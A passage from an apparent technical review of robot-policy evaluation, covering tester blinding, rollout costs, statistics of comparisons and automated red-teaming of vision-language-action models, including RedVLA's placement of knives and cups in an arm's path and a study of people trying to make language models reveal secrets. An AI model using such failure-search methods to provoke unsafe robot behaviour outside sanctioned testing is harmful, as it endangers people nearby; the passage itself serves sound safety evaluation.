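Only three of the five versions took part in the original sessions. The team tested the other two later from the same saved layouts, and all five ran together in only three blocks. Comparisons between a version from the original sessions and one tested later could therefore be affected by the kind of change that Kress-Gazit and colleagues experienced. The main result does not have this problem, because the best version and the baseline were both in the original sessions. In 21 blocks with a blurred camera image or an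 unfamiliar pot layout, the best version did better than the baseline in 11 and worse in none.

When a computer blurs the robot's camera image, a tester can't make the disturbance gentler for a system they favour, as they could when pushing a cup by hand. But if a team excluded every push it couldn't reproduce, it would lose many of the improvised attacks that adversarial testers are there to invent.

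### Blinding an adversarial tester

In the protocols above, the operator sets up the scene and then mostly watches. An adversarial tester has to study the robot's movements to decide when and where to interfere, and can sometimes recognise the policy from those movements. Wang and colleagues report that every policy that used one type of action output jittered in place on the physical robot and never completed a task. An operator could probably recognise such a policy within seconds, even under an alias. Other policies may differ in subtler ways, such as how long they pause between action chunks or how high the arm is when it approaches the cup.

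Testers who recognise a policy by the way it moves may treat it differently, and this risk is greater for developers than for outsiders. An outsider may learn to tell the jerky policy from the smooth one without knowing which of them the team built, and so has little reason to favour either. A developer who has watched a policy for months will recognise it as their own. Teams should therefore recruit adversarial testers who have never seen the policies move.

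A team can check whether its blinding worked by having the tester guess which policy is running. If two policies appear in random order over 20 rollouts, guessing blindly should give about 10 correct answers, and 17 or more would come up about once in 800 sets of 20. The tester should write down each guess before the rollout ends, because a tester who assumes that the team's own policy is better can often guess correctly from the outcome. Frequent correct guesses are a reason to measure the pushes on video and compare their speed and distance, though they don't prove that the tester treated the policies differently.

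In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu and colleagues proposed a way to prevent some of this bias, though they had not yet put it into use. The tester prepares the scene before the computer chooses a policy, and isn't told which one it chose. They argue that the tester then can't reverse the ranking of two policies if one is better, which is true if that policy is better from every starting position. But if policy A does better with the cup on the left and policy B with the cup on the right, a tester who likes putting cups on the left will favour A without knowing it. The problem is more serious in an adversarial test, because the tester deliberately concentrates on a few positions.

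A tester who recognises which policy is running can favour it more easily with a push than with a change of instruction. The tester can vary the timing, force, direction and distance of a push, but only the timing of an instruction change if the team has fixed the new wording in advance.

### What the first policy teaches the tester

Even an impartial tester learns from one policy how to attack the next. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and both often lose the cup when somebody slides it to the left. Each succeeds in 70% of rollouts until the tester discovers this weakness, which takes ten rollouts, and in 40% afterwards.

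Suppose policies A and B are equally robust, and after 10 rollouts the tester discovers a disturbance that lowers either policy's success rate from 70% to 40%. If the tester runs 20 rollouts against A and then 20 against B, A should succeed about 11 times and B about 8 times. B looks worse only because it was tested later. If the tester alternates between them, each policy gets five rollouts before the discovery and 15 after it, and should succeed between 9 and 10 times.

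Conversely, if only A has the weakness, a tester who keeps sliding cups to the left will make B look stronger than it is.

Giving half the testers A first and the other half B first helps only if the two policies teach the testers equally much. Suppose A drops the cup so obviously that every tester soon notices the weakness, while B often recovers, so that a tester who has seen only B never notices. These could be the success rates:

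| Policy | Tester new to both policies | Tester who has already attacked the other policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The averages are equal, although B is much harder for a newcomer to defeat. Which column matters depends on where the robot will work, because most people who interfere with it in a shop will never have seen it before, while people who work with it in an office will know its quirks within a week. A team can report both columns, but each then uses only half the rollouts.

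### Remedies and their costs

Randomising the order of the policies is the easiest remedy. The team needs software that can switch policies between rollouts, and it often needs enough computing power to keep all of them loaded. Testers also get little time with any one policy, so they may miss weaknesses that take several attempts in a row to find. Randomisation does not solve the problem of unequal learning.

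Testers can also commit to a disturbance before the computer chooses the policy. For example, a tester might write "slide the cup 15 cm to the left when the gripper is 10 cm away" and then apply it to whichever policy comes next. This prevents testers from saving milder disturbances for a policy they favour, but still lets them learn between rollouts. However, they can't react to what the robot does during the rollout, which is the main reason to use a free-form protocol. Committing in advance is therefore better for comparing policies than for finding new failures. It also doesn't guarantee that the tester pushes equally hard each time, so the team still has to measure the pushes.

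Having one person run the test and another score it reduces the effect of leniency. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs a behaviour write the success criteria and that somebody else judge the rollouts, which makes unclear wording easier to detect. They also advise against using the people who recorded the demonstrations as evaluators, because those people know how to set up the scene for success. In an adversarial test, someone who wasn't in the room could score recordings with the policy names removed.

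The main drawback of scoring from recordings is the time it takes. If each rollout lasted 90 seconds, watching 420 recordings once would take ten and a half hours. A camera may also miss something that a person at the table would see, such as whether the gripper is still touching the cup. Scorers can disagree, so the team should have two people score some of the same rollouts. The TRI LBM Team's evaluators filled in checklists of completed steps by hand, and the team added a quality check to measure how reliable those checklists were.

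Using several testers makes the result depend less on one person's habits, but only if every tester attacks every policy. If Ana tests only policy A and Ben tests only policy B, the team can't tell whether one policy failed more often because it was weaker or because its tester was better. If the team is concerned that testers may improve with practice, it can instead randomly assign each person to one policy. It then needs many more people, because a handful of testers per policy could differ in skill by chance.

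Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend having the same person or group do all the evaluations, for consistency. This suits ordinary tests, where the evaluator should influence the outcome as little as possible. In an adversarial test, using a single tester gives consistent results, but they cover only the weaknesses that person happens to find. Additional testers need training and robot time. Rollouts by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so four testers with ten rollouts each provide less information than 40 independent rollouts would.

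## Cost, number of trials and what they can prove

Remedies for tester bias require extra rollouts or extra people, and both are expensive on physical robots. After the TRI LBM Team finished its 1,800 physical rollouts, it found an error in how it had scaled some of the training data. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so the team measured the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment.

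### What a rollout costs

The time for one rollout includes the robot's movement, the scoring and the reset of the scene. If these take t minutes in total and the robot is in working order for a share u of the session, then

rollouts per hour = 60u / t

In the hypothetical cup test, each rollout might take 1.5 minutes for the robot's motion, half a minute for scoring and 2.5 minutes for resetting the scene, or 4.5 minutes in total. If the robot is in working order 90% of the time, the team completes 12 rollouts an hour.

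If m people run the test at an hourly wage of w, and repairs cost an average of r per rollout, then

cost per rollout = m × w / (rollouts per hour) + r

Two people run the cup test, the tester and someone who scores the rollouts and can stop the arm. At $40 an hour each, their time costs $6.67 per rollout. Replacing a $1,000 gripper every 500 rollouts would add $2, for a total of $8.67. This excludes the price of the robot and the computers.

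A team looking for weaknesses also needs to know what each new failure mode costs. This rises during a test, because common failures tend to turn up first. If a failure mode has a chance p of appearing in any one rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The sum of these chances over all failure modes is the number of different modes the team should expect to see. Suppose a policy has five failure modes, which occur in 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of rollouts. The team should see about three of them in the first 20 rollouts, at roughly $57 per mode, and only about 1.5 more in the next 80, at roughly $470 per mode.

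A real team doesn't know these chances, but it can use its results to decide whether to continue. If four failure modes have each appeared exactly once in 100 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout shows a new one is roughly 4 in 100. This is the Good-Turing estimate. It assumes that the tester keeps interfering in the same way, so it can be too low when the tester tries a new kind of interference.

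### Throughput in practice

Real programmes can be much slower than 12 rollouts an hour. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators and built a fleet of more than 100 robots in five countries. In 41 days, they ran 5,699 paired comparisons (11,398 rollouts) in the Open Track and about 2,460 rollouts in the Fine-tune Track. That is about 11 rollouts a day per operator if all 30 worked every day, or about 16 if they worked five days a week.

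These are rough lower estimates, since there may often have been fewer than 30 operators. The operators also had to set up robots in places such as homes, parks and food courts, think of tasks and rate the results. There were three times as many robots as operators, so the number of people probably limited the programme more than the number of robots did.

Safety problems also reduce the number of rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single rollout and another on a microwave task after nine. They counted the remaining rollouts as failures, so a score of 0 out of 25 can come from one attempt, though they mark both cases in their results. An adversarial tester could cause more such stops by pushing the robot into awkward positions.

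*AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that evaluates policies on physical robots around the clock with minimal human involvement, and its results closely match those of tests run by people. A team could use such a system for undisturbed rollouts and save its testers for the disturbed ones. For a fair comparison, the team would still need some undisturbed rollouts in the testers' own sessions.

Careful protocols also take time. The TRI LBM Team found that matching each scene to a reference image slowed rollouts. It also had people who hadn't run the trials recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. These reviewers disagreed with the original success score in 2.31% of cases and with individual checklist answers in 6.25%. Scoring mistakes this small matter much less than chance variation when a result comes from only 50 rollouts.

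### Rare failures

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rollouts, rounded up. For a failure with a 1% chance per rollout, n is 299, which takes about 25 hours at 12 rollouts an hour and costs about $2,600 in the invented example. A failure with a 10% chance needs 29 rollouts, and one with a 0.1% chance needs 2,995.

Adversarial testers are useful because they can make rare failures quicker to observe. If a tester finds a push that raises the chance of a failure from 1% to 20%, 14 rollouts give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they take little more than an hour. The 20% does not measure how often the robot fails in everyday use.

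By the same calculation, a policy with a perfect score may still fail sometimes. π0.5 put the mug on the coaster in all 25 of Nguyen and colleagues' rollouts, but a policy that fails 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. As a rule of thumb, if a policy never fails in n rollouts, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n.

### Seven successes in ten

A *confidence interval* is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If a team calculates 95% intervals for many tests, at least 95% of them should contain the true rate, provided the rollouts are independent. The table gives exact 95% intervals for a policy that succeeds in 70% of its rollouts.

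| Result | 95% confidence interval | Time at 12 rollouts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 50 minutes |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 35 of 50 | 55% to 82% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Seven successes in ten rollouts could come from a policy that usually fails or from one that almost always succeeds. The confidence interval narrows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

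### Comparing two policies

To compare two policies, a team usually accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. It also chooses the test's *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that is really there. For 80% power, the number of rollouts per policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

where pA and pB are the true success rates. For 60% against 40%, this gives 95, and other standard versions of the formula give slightly more. Testing both policies would take about 16 hours. For 55% against 45%, each policy needs about 390 rollouts.

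With 50 rollouts per policy, the team would detect the difference between success rates of 60% and 40% only about half the time, and with 20 rollouts only about a quarter of the time. Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 20 rollouts per policy and success rates near 50%, a standard significance test requires a gap of about eight successes, or 40 percentage points, so a true gap of 20 points can pass only if chance makes it look twice as large.

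The TRI LBM Team warned of this problem, writing that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". It ran 200 rollouts per condition in simulation and 50 on the physical robots, and found that many effects were measurable only with larger samples than usual. It also made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, so that policies had room to do better or worse.

Even 200 rollouts often weren't enough to show a clear difference between policies. The team compared policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with policies trained on that task alone. In simulation, the pretrained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under nominal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed things like lighting, textures and camera positions. Changing the conditions can therefore make a difference between policies easier to detect, as long as the policies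 don't all start failing.

The team points out that its intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. If a laboratory trained the same policy again on the same data, the new copy might do better or worse. Testing one copy of each policy can show which copy is better, but it doesn't prove that one training method is better.

### Sixty rollouts by three testers

The formulas above assume that rollouts are independent, which those by the same tester usually aren't. If each tester runs k rollouts, N rollouts provide about as much information as

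N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts by the same tester. With three testers, 20 rollouts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 rollouts count as 60 / 2.9, or about 21. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 13 percentage points to 21.

However many rollouts three testers do, their results can't count as more than 3 / 0.1 = 30 independent rollouts. Twelve testers doing five rollouts each would also produce 60 rollouts, but these would count as about 43 independent ones.

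The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a team should estimate it from its own data. It matters most if the team wants to know how often a policy fails when different people interfere with it. It matters less in a comparison where every tester attacks both policies, because a harsh tester lowers both success rates and much of that effect cancels out. The part that remains comes from some testers being better at breaking one policy than the other.

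Locations can have the same effect as testers. If Nguyen and colleagues had split each site's comparisons across the two halves of their data, instead of keeping them together, the halves could have seemed to agree more than they really did.

### Why a team can't stop whenever it likes

If a team checks physical results as they arrive and stops as soon as one policy is clearly ahead, an ordinary statistical test will produce too many false positives. One of two equally good policies will sometimes be ahead by chance, and each check is another opportunity to mistake that lead for a real difference. If the team checks ten times at even intervals, accepting a 5% risk each time, its chance of declaring a false difference is about 19%.

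Adding rollouts after an inconclusive result causes the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, call this inadvertent p-hacking and propose a *sequential test* called STEP. Evaluators choose the acceptable risk and a maximum number of rollouts before they start. After each pair of rollouts, one per policy, they use STEP to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. If the policies perform too similarly, the test can reach the maximum without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier sequential tests.

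A later method, N-SCORE, shows more simply how a test can allow continuous checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score X = 1. To test whether a new policy is better than an old one, they update it after each pair of rollouts:

X becomes X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)]

Each result lies between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair affects the evidence. The method adjusts ξ using earlier results. The team declares the new policy better if X reaches 20.

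The threshold comes from the mathematics of betting. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that isn't in their favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long they play. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X behaves like the gambler's money. The team can therefore check it after every pair without raising the false-positive risk above 5%.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. It halves when the reverse happens and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. Eight wins without a loss would raise X to 25.6 and end the test.

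### Graded scores

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a pair in which both policies fail provides no evidence, which wastes many rollouts on difficult tasks. Under graded scoring, if the new policy completes six of eight steps and the old one completes two, their results are 0.75 and 0.25. With ξ at 0.5, X grows by a quarter even though neither policy finished the task.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues measured how many rollouts this saves by reanalysing the TRI LBM Team's recorded results on five physical and five simulated tasks. The table shows the total rollouts each method would have used. If a method couldn't distinguish the two policies on a task, the total includes all the rollouts for that task.

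| Method | Physical rollouts | Simulated rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number per policy | 500 | 2,000 |
| Sequential, pass or fail (STEP) | 376 | 1,280 |
| Sequential, graded (N-SCORE) | 286 | 598 |

Another graded sequential test, called WSR, used only 260 physical rollouts and 604 simulated ones, so on these tasks the savings seem to come mostly from grading results and stopping early, and less from the particular formula. On two physical tasks, slicing an apple and cleaning up litter, the graded tests could tell the policies apart but the pass-or-fail tests couldn't.

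A graded test compares average progress, so it can favour a policy that gets further but rarely finishes. This could mislead a team in a disturbance test, because a robot that lifts the cup quickly and then drops it after every push may earn more partial credit than one that recovers slowly and runs out of time. The team needs to decide which steps earn credit before it sees the results.

Sequential tests also assume that conditions stay the same, which may not be true if an adversarial tester learns during the session. Running the policies in random order within each pair reduces the problem. The team should also hide the running evidence score from the tester, who might otherwise push harder when a favoured policy is about to lose.

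### Ranking several policies

The risk of a false result grows with the number of comparisons. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one false result would be about 66%. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the pairs, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence and therefore more rollouts.

AnyRank, a method by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), uses the error budget more efficiently. It runs an N-SCORE test for every pair of policies. Once it decides a pair, it passes that pair's share of the budget to the undecided ones, and it tends to choose the next rollout where a decision looks close. On results for four policies from *RoboArena*, it needed about half as many rollouts as the Bonferroni method to rank them completely. A team can also supply a guess at the ranking, for instance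 from simulation. A wrong guess may require extra rollouts but doesn't increase the risk of a false ranking.

AnyRank sometimes leaves policies unranked. With seven *RoboArena* policies and 5,106 rollouts, it placed π0 sixth and another policy last but couldn't order the top five, whose average progress scores ranged from 40% to 46%. Bradley-Terry models always produced a complete order, but for the seven policies that order changed as the data grew. On the four-policy set, the standard Bradley-Terry model ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST after 1,200 rollouts, while AnyRank, using all the data at a 10% error limit, ranked π0-FAST higher.

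Nguyen and colleagues reduced the cost differently, by choosing which policies should meet next. Their *active matchmaking* favours the pairs about which one more comparison should teach the most. If a pair has met n times and the variance of its results is v, the expected gain in precision is

√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

For the same v, another comparison is worth about 13 times as much for a pair that has met 4 times as for one that has met 25 times. With active matchmaking, the ranking needed 400 to 500 comparisons to agree with the full-data ranking on about 90% of pairs, while random pairing needed roughly 1,000. Each comparison takes two rollouts, so active matchmaking saves at least 1,000 rollouts.

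Agreement is measured against Nguyen and colleagues' own final ranking, which could be wrong, and unlike AnyRank, the method doesn't limit the risk of error. Higher agreement also takes many more comparisons. When the team drew random subsets of its data, average agreement reached 90% at about 1,123 comparisons and 95% at about 4,755. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so the extra 3,600 comparisons put only one or two more pairs in the same order as the final ranking.

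### What ordinary disturbance tests can support

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues report that manipulation studies usually run 10 to 60 rollouts per setting. The physical disturbance tests in the earlier sections fall in the lower half of that range. *Ego Guidance* used 10 per condition, Pan and colleagues 20 per task, and Zhou and colleagues 30 per setting.

The table shows Fisher's exact test applied to some of their results. Its last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true success rates were equal.

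| Comparison | Successes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cucumber task, without and with a tablecloth | 9 of 10, 7 of 10 | 58% |
| Cucumber task, without and with a carrot beside it | 9 of 10, 4 of 10 | 6% |
| Flower task, without and with a tablecloth | 9 of 10, 2 of 10 | under 1% |
| Robot alone, and with a person doing part of the task | 12 of 30, 4 of 30 | 4% |
| Object moved as the gripper approached, without and with Pan and colleagues' added system | 9 of 20, 15 of 20 | 11% |
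| All three of their disturbed tasks together | 24 of 60, 41 of 60 | under 1% |

Ten rollouts per condition are enough to show that a disturbance nearly destroys a policy's performance, as the tablecloth did on the flower task, but too few to show that a moderate drop is real. A result of 9 successes against 7, for example, is close to no evidence. Ten rollouts also have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1% of rollouts.

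In Pan and colleagues' trials, the improvement on any one of the three disturbed tasks would not pass a 5% significance threshold, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be chance if the 60 rollouts were close to independent. The results support the claim that the system helps when somebody moves things by hand, but they are too weak to show which kind of movement it helps with most.

Many disturbance tests aim to show that one policy is more robust than another, meaning that interference lowers its success rate by less. Each of the two drops has its own uncertainty. If all four success rates (each policy with and without interference) are near 50%, detecting a 20-point difference between the drops takes about 196 rollouts per condition. The total of 784 rollouts is roughly four times as many as a simple comparison of two policies needs, and takes about 65 hours at 12 rollouts an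 hour.

The same problem affects the idea that Pan and colleagues' system helps more under disturbance than without it. The system raised success by 28.3 points on the disturbed tasks and 16.6 points on the undisturbed alignment tasks. If each group of tasks had 60 rollouts with each version, the margin of error on the 11.7-point difference between these gains is about 24 points.

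## What people find and what automated search finds

At 12 rollouts an hour, 3,200 rollouts on a physical arm would take about 267 hours. A simulator can run that many in one automated search, and nobody has to reset the scene. The search algorithm usually uses the failures it finds to choose what to try next. Search methods differ mainly in what they can change.

### Bending the object

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, change the shape of the object that the robot handles. A person or an AI model picks a few points on the surface to move and others to hold still, and a program bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. The search then works in rounds:

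1. It moves the chosen points by random amounts to create a set of deformed objects.
2. The policy attempts the task with each object in simulation, from many starting positions at once.
3. The search keeps the objects with the lowest success rates and discards the rest.
4. It copies the survivors, shifts a random selection of points on each copy, and returns to step 2.

One search needs hundreds of deformations, and each takes about 22 seconds to make, so a computer making 300 of them one at a time would take just under two hours.

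The team tested Contact-GraspNet, a program that predicts where to grip an object, on 22 household objects. The search reduced its success rate by an average of 76.3%, which would take a 90% success rate down to about 21%. Random changes to randomly chosen points reduced it by 63.3%, so the guided search added only 13 percentage points to the reduction. When the team allowed only small deformations, the reduction was still 58.3%.

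Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on physical arms:

| Object | Trials per shape | Original shape | Deformed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second deformation | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, the success rates with the two plugs were 25% and 45%, close to the physical results. This is good evidence that a simulated search can find shapes that also cause failures on a real arm. But the plug policy receives the plug's position as numbers instead of images, and Contact-GraspNet only chooses grips, so a VLA might have trouble with different shapes.

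### Predicting failures from edited photographs

RoboART, a system from Majumdar and colleagues, avoids running the robot under the new conditions by editing photographs from the start of ordinary rollouts. An image generator adds a change such as blue light or a laptop on the table, and a second AI model rejects edits that don't match the request.

RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited photograph is to the policy. It compares the numbers that the policy computes from the photograph with those it computes from training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART flags the photograph. The team sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. The prediction for a new condition is

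predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited photographs flagged

For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary photographs. If the threshold flags 90 of 100 photographs edited to show blue light, RoboART predicts a 10% success rate under blue light.

The team checked RoboART's predictions for two policies under twelve conditions, with at least 20 physical rollouts per policy and condition. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With only 20 rollouts, a measured rate can easily be 9 points from the true one by chance, so the 10-point error is about as small as the experiment could show. The 19-point error is noticeably worse, but RoboART still ranked the conditions fairly well for both policies, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

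Checking one policy under all twelve conditions would take 20 hours at 12 rollouts an hour, while RoboART needs only 1,200 edited photographs. When the team added training demonstrations recorded under the three conditions with the worst predictions, the policy's success rate under those conditions rose to two to seven times what it had been.

Researchers chose the twelve conditions, so RoboART ranked problems they already suspected and did not discover new ones. It also can't detect a change that doesn't show in the first photograph, such as a heavier cup or a hand that arrives three seconds later.

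### Collecting varied failures

An algorithm that looks only for the highest failure rate may return many versions of the same failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, which avoids this with an archive like Q-DIG's, but fills it with scenes instead of instructions. Q-DEG changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and of reflections.

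If a new scene makes the instruction false, a program moves the objects as little as possible so that the instruction is true again. For example, if the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to end up near the plate. The policy then attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG scores a scene by its failure rate but gives it zero if all four attempts fail, because the task may have become impossible.

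Q-DEG reduces the policy's internal activity when it first processes a scene to two numbers, and uses them to sort scenes in the archive. A failure scores higher if it falls in a part of the archive with few failures so far, so the search favours scenes that the policy processes differently, even if they might look alike to a person.

Zhao and colleagues ran 3,200 simulated rollouts per search, enough for 800 scenes. They compared Q-DEG against two other methods, small random changes to the ordinary scene and a search that rewarded only failure. The table shows the percentage success rates of three VLAs in the scenes each method found. It includes only scenes in which the policy both failed and succeeded at least once during the search.

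| Source of the scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark scenes | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Small random changes | 29.2 | 56.3 | 77.4 |
| Search for failure only | 27.9 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
| Q-DEG | 54.8 | 47.2 | 38.0 |

Small random changes were enough to cause many failures in π0-FAST, and Q-DEG's scenes were the easiest of the three kinds for that policy. Q-DEG was most useful against π0.5, the hardest of the three policies to make fail. There it found more scenes than the other methods, and harder ones. Its scenes were the most varied for all three policies.

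The team ran 832 rollouts in a simulated copy of a real set-up, then trained π0.5 further on its own successful rollouts from the difficult scenes. On a physical Kinova arm, the retrained policy moved its gripper to the right bowl more consistently than the original. But the team didn't rebuild the scenes where the policy failed in simulation around the physical arm, so the experiment can't show whether those scenes would have caused failures there too.

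### Moving a hazard towards the arm

In *RedVLA*, Zhang and colleagues add hazardous or fragile objects to otherwise ordinary scenes and use the robot's path to search for placements that lead to unsafe behaviour. They first record undisturbed rollouts to find where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it moves back and forth. They then put the hazard in one of these areas and run the policy. If nothing unsafe happens, the algorithm moves the hazard up to a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or towards the point where the gripper closed if the aim is to make the robot grab the hazard. After ten rounds, the hazard has moved at most ten centimetres.

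The 95.5% rate of unsafe events for π0.5 comes from a search that stops as soon as the event occurs. When the team reran π0.5 in scenes tuned on it, the event occurred in 59.3% of single attempts, compared with 57.0% in scenes the algorithm hadn't yet tuned. The finished scenes therefore produce the event much less often than the 95.5% rate, and most of their effect seems to come from choosing a good starting area.

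On physical Franka arms, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in more than 90% of undisturbed attempts at three simple tasks. The team then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's route. The robots grabbed the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten trials per task. The paper describes no rounds of refinement on the physical arms, so this test supports the idea of putting hazards in the robot's path more than the algorithm.

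### Comparing the methods with a person

The table compares these four methods with an adversarial tester. The tester's speed and cost come from the invented cup test.

| | Person at the table | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Anything within the safety limits | Only what its designers made adjustable |
| Speed | About 12 rollouts an hour | Often thousands of simulated rollouts per search |
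| Cost | About $8.67 per rollout | Computing time, plus the work of building the simulation |
| Realism | Real objects, light and contact | As good as the simulator or image editor |
| Reaction during a rollout | Yes | None in these four methods |
| Repeatability | No two pushes are identical | Can restore the same scene exactly |
| Variety | Depends on the tester's ideas and habits | Often low unless the algorithm rewards it |

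The largest difference is that a person can react to the robot during a trial. All four methods fix the disturbance before the robot moves, so none of them could have found that a policy loses a cup when somebody slides it away at the last moment. Automated search could test such disturbances in a simulator. *LIBERO-MAX* already changes scenes in the middle of a task, and *HARP-Bench* has animated people who pick up objects. An algorithm could vary the timing and speed of the animated hand, but it would still be choosing among movements that a programmer had provided, whereas a tester who sees the arm hesitate can try something nobody had planned.

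The low cost of a simulated rollout doesn't include the work of building the simulation. Majumdar and colleagues note that it can take people months to build an accurate simulation of a new environment for a camera-based policy. A company that tests one robot in one kitchen might find it cheaper to hire testers, while a laboratory that tests every new version of a policy can reuse the simulation.

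Realism matters more for an automated search than for an ordinary simulated test, because an algorithm that looks for failures will also find those caused by errors in the simulator's friction or contact. If the simulated cup is too slippery, the search may return dozens of scenes in which the cup slips out of the gripper, none of which would happen on a real table. A person disturbing a physical robot doesn't have this problem, but they can wrongly believe they caused a failure that would have happened anyway.

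An algorithm can repeat a scene more reliably than a person can, but the same scene can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, as the repeated runs in *RedVLA* show. A failure therefore needs repeating whether a person or an algorithm found it.

### Evidence from direct comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a study in which human testers and an automated search attacked the same manipulation policy on a physical arm. Researchers have compared a person with a simulated adversary as training partners for a robot, but they measured how well the robot learned to grasp, not which failures each partner could find. The comparisons in *Embodied Red Teaming* and Q-DIG involve instructions, and neither study ran a robot on human attempts to make it fail.

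Goel and colleagues come closest with physical objects. In one version of their method, they selected the points to deform by hand, and in the other, ChatGPT selected them from pictures of the object. The table gives the average reduction in the simulated success rate, as a percentage of the original rate:

| Task | Points chosen by hand | Points chosen by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 63.4% | 76.3% |
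| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 61.9% |
| Inserting a plug, using its position | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 71.7% | 77.7% |

Points chosen by people and points chosen by ChatGPT each did better on two of the four tasks. On the drawer, ChatGPT's choices produced much more distorted shapes, but these did less harm. ChatGPT also chose poor points on specialised parts such as USB connectors, possibly because it had seen few of them in training. The results suggest that human knowledge can help an algorithm on some tasks. They don't show how many failures a person would have found alone, because the same algorithm did all the searching once the points were chosen.

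There is far more evidence about language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on Crucible, a public website where users try, for example, to make a model reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

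Automation may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own methods. People who can write an attack program may also be better at attacking models by hand. They may also automate only after failing a challenge by hand, which would make automation look worse than it is. The company that ran the study also runs Crucible.

The number of attempts is the main reason to doubt that the result carries over to robots. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Part of that gap arises because Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Even so, an automated attacker can easily send hundreds of prompts, but on a physical arm at 12 rollouts an hour, 472 attempts would take 39 hours and eight would take 40 minutes.

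Scoring is also easier on Crucible, where a computer checks whether the user has obtained the secret. On a physical robot, a person usually has to judge success. The language-model results may therefore carry over best to simulated robots, where rollouts are quick and easy to run and the computer knows where every object is. They are weak evidence about a search run on a physical arm.

### A fair comparison

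A team could settle the question for one policy by having human testers and a search algorithm attack the same version of it on the same arm, under the same limits on what they may change and by how much. Each side would get 24 robot hours, or about 288 rollouts. Six testers would get four hours each, as would six runs of the search with different random starting points.

The automated search could use simulation beforehand to decide what to try on the arm. The team should report the computing time and all the working hours for both the human testers and the search, including the hours spent building the simulation. Otherwise, the search could win partly because of months of human preparation that the comparison left out.

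The score should be the number of distinct failure modes, because a side could run up a high failure rate by repeating one successful trick. Counting them would take three steps:

1. Somebody outside both sides writes a test card for each failure that a side reports.
2. An operator who doesn't know which side reported it repeats each card ten times, mixed with nominal rollouts, and the team drops failures that don't recur.
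3. Two scorers watch the recordings without knowing which side found what, and group the failures into modes using definitions that the team wrote in advance.

Because scorers could easily guess that a push in the middle of a rollout came from a person, the team could hold two contests. In the first, people and algorithms may change only the starting scene, to test who searches the same space better. In the second, the human testers may also interfere during the rollout, to show how much being able to react helps them. The second contest's results would be less certain because its scorers would not be properly blind.

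A comparison of people and automated search should also include changes chosen at random from those allowed. Random deformations already caused most of the performance loss in Geometric Red-Teaming, and neither people nor algorithms deserve credit for failures that random changes would also have caused.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

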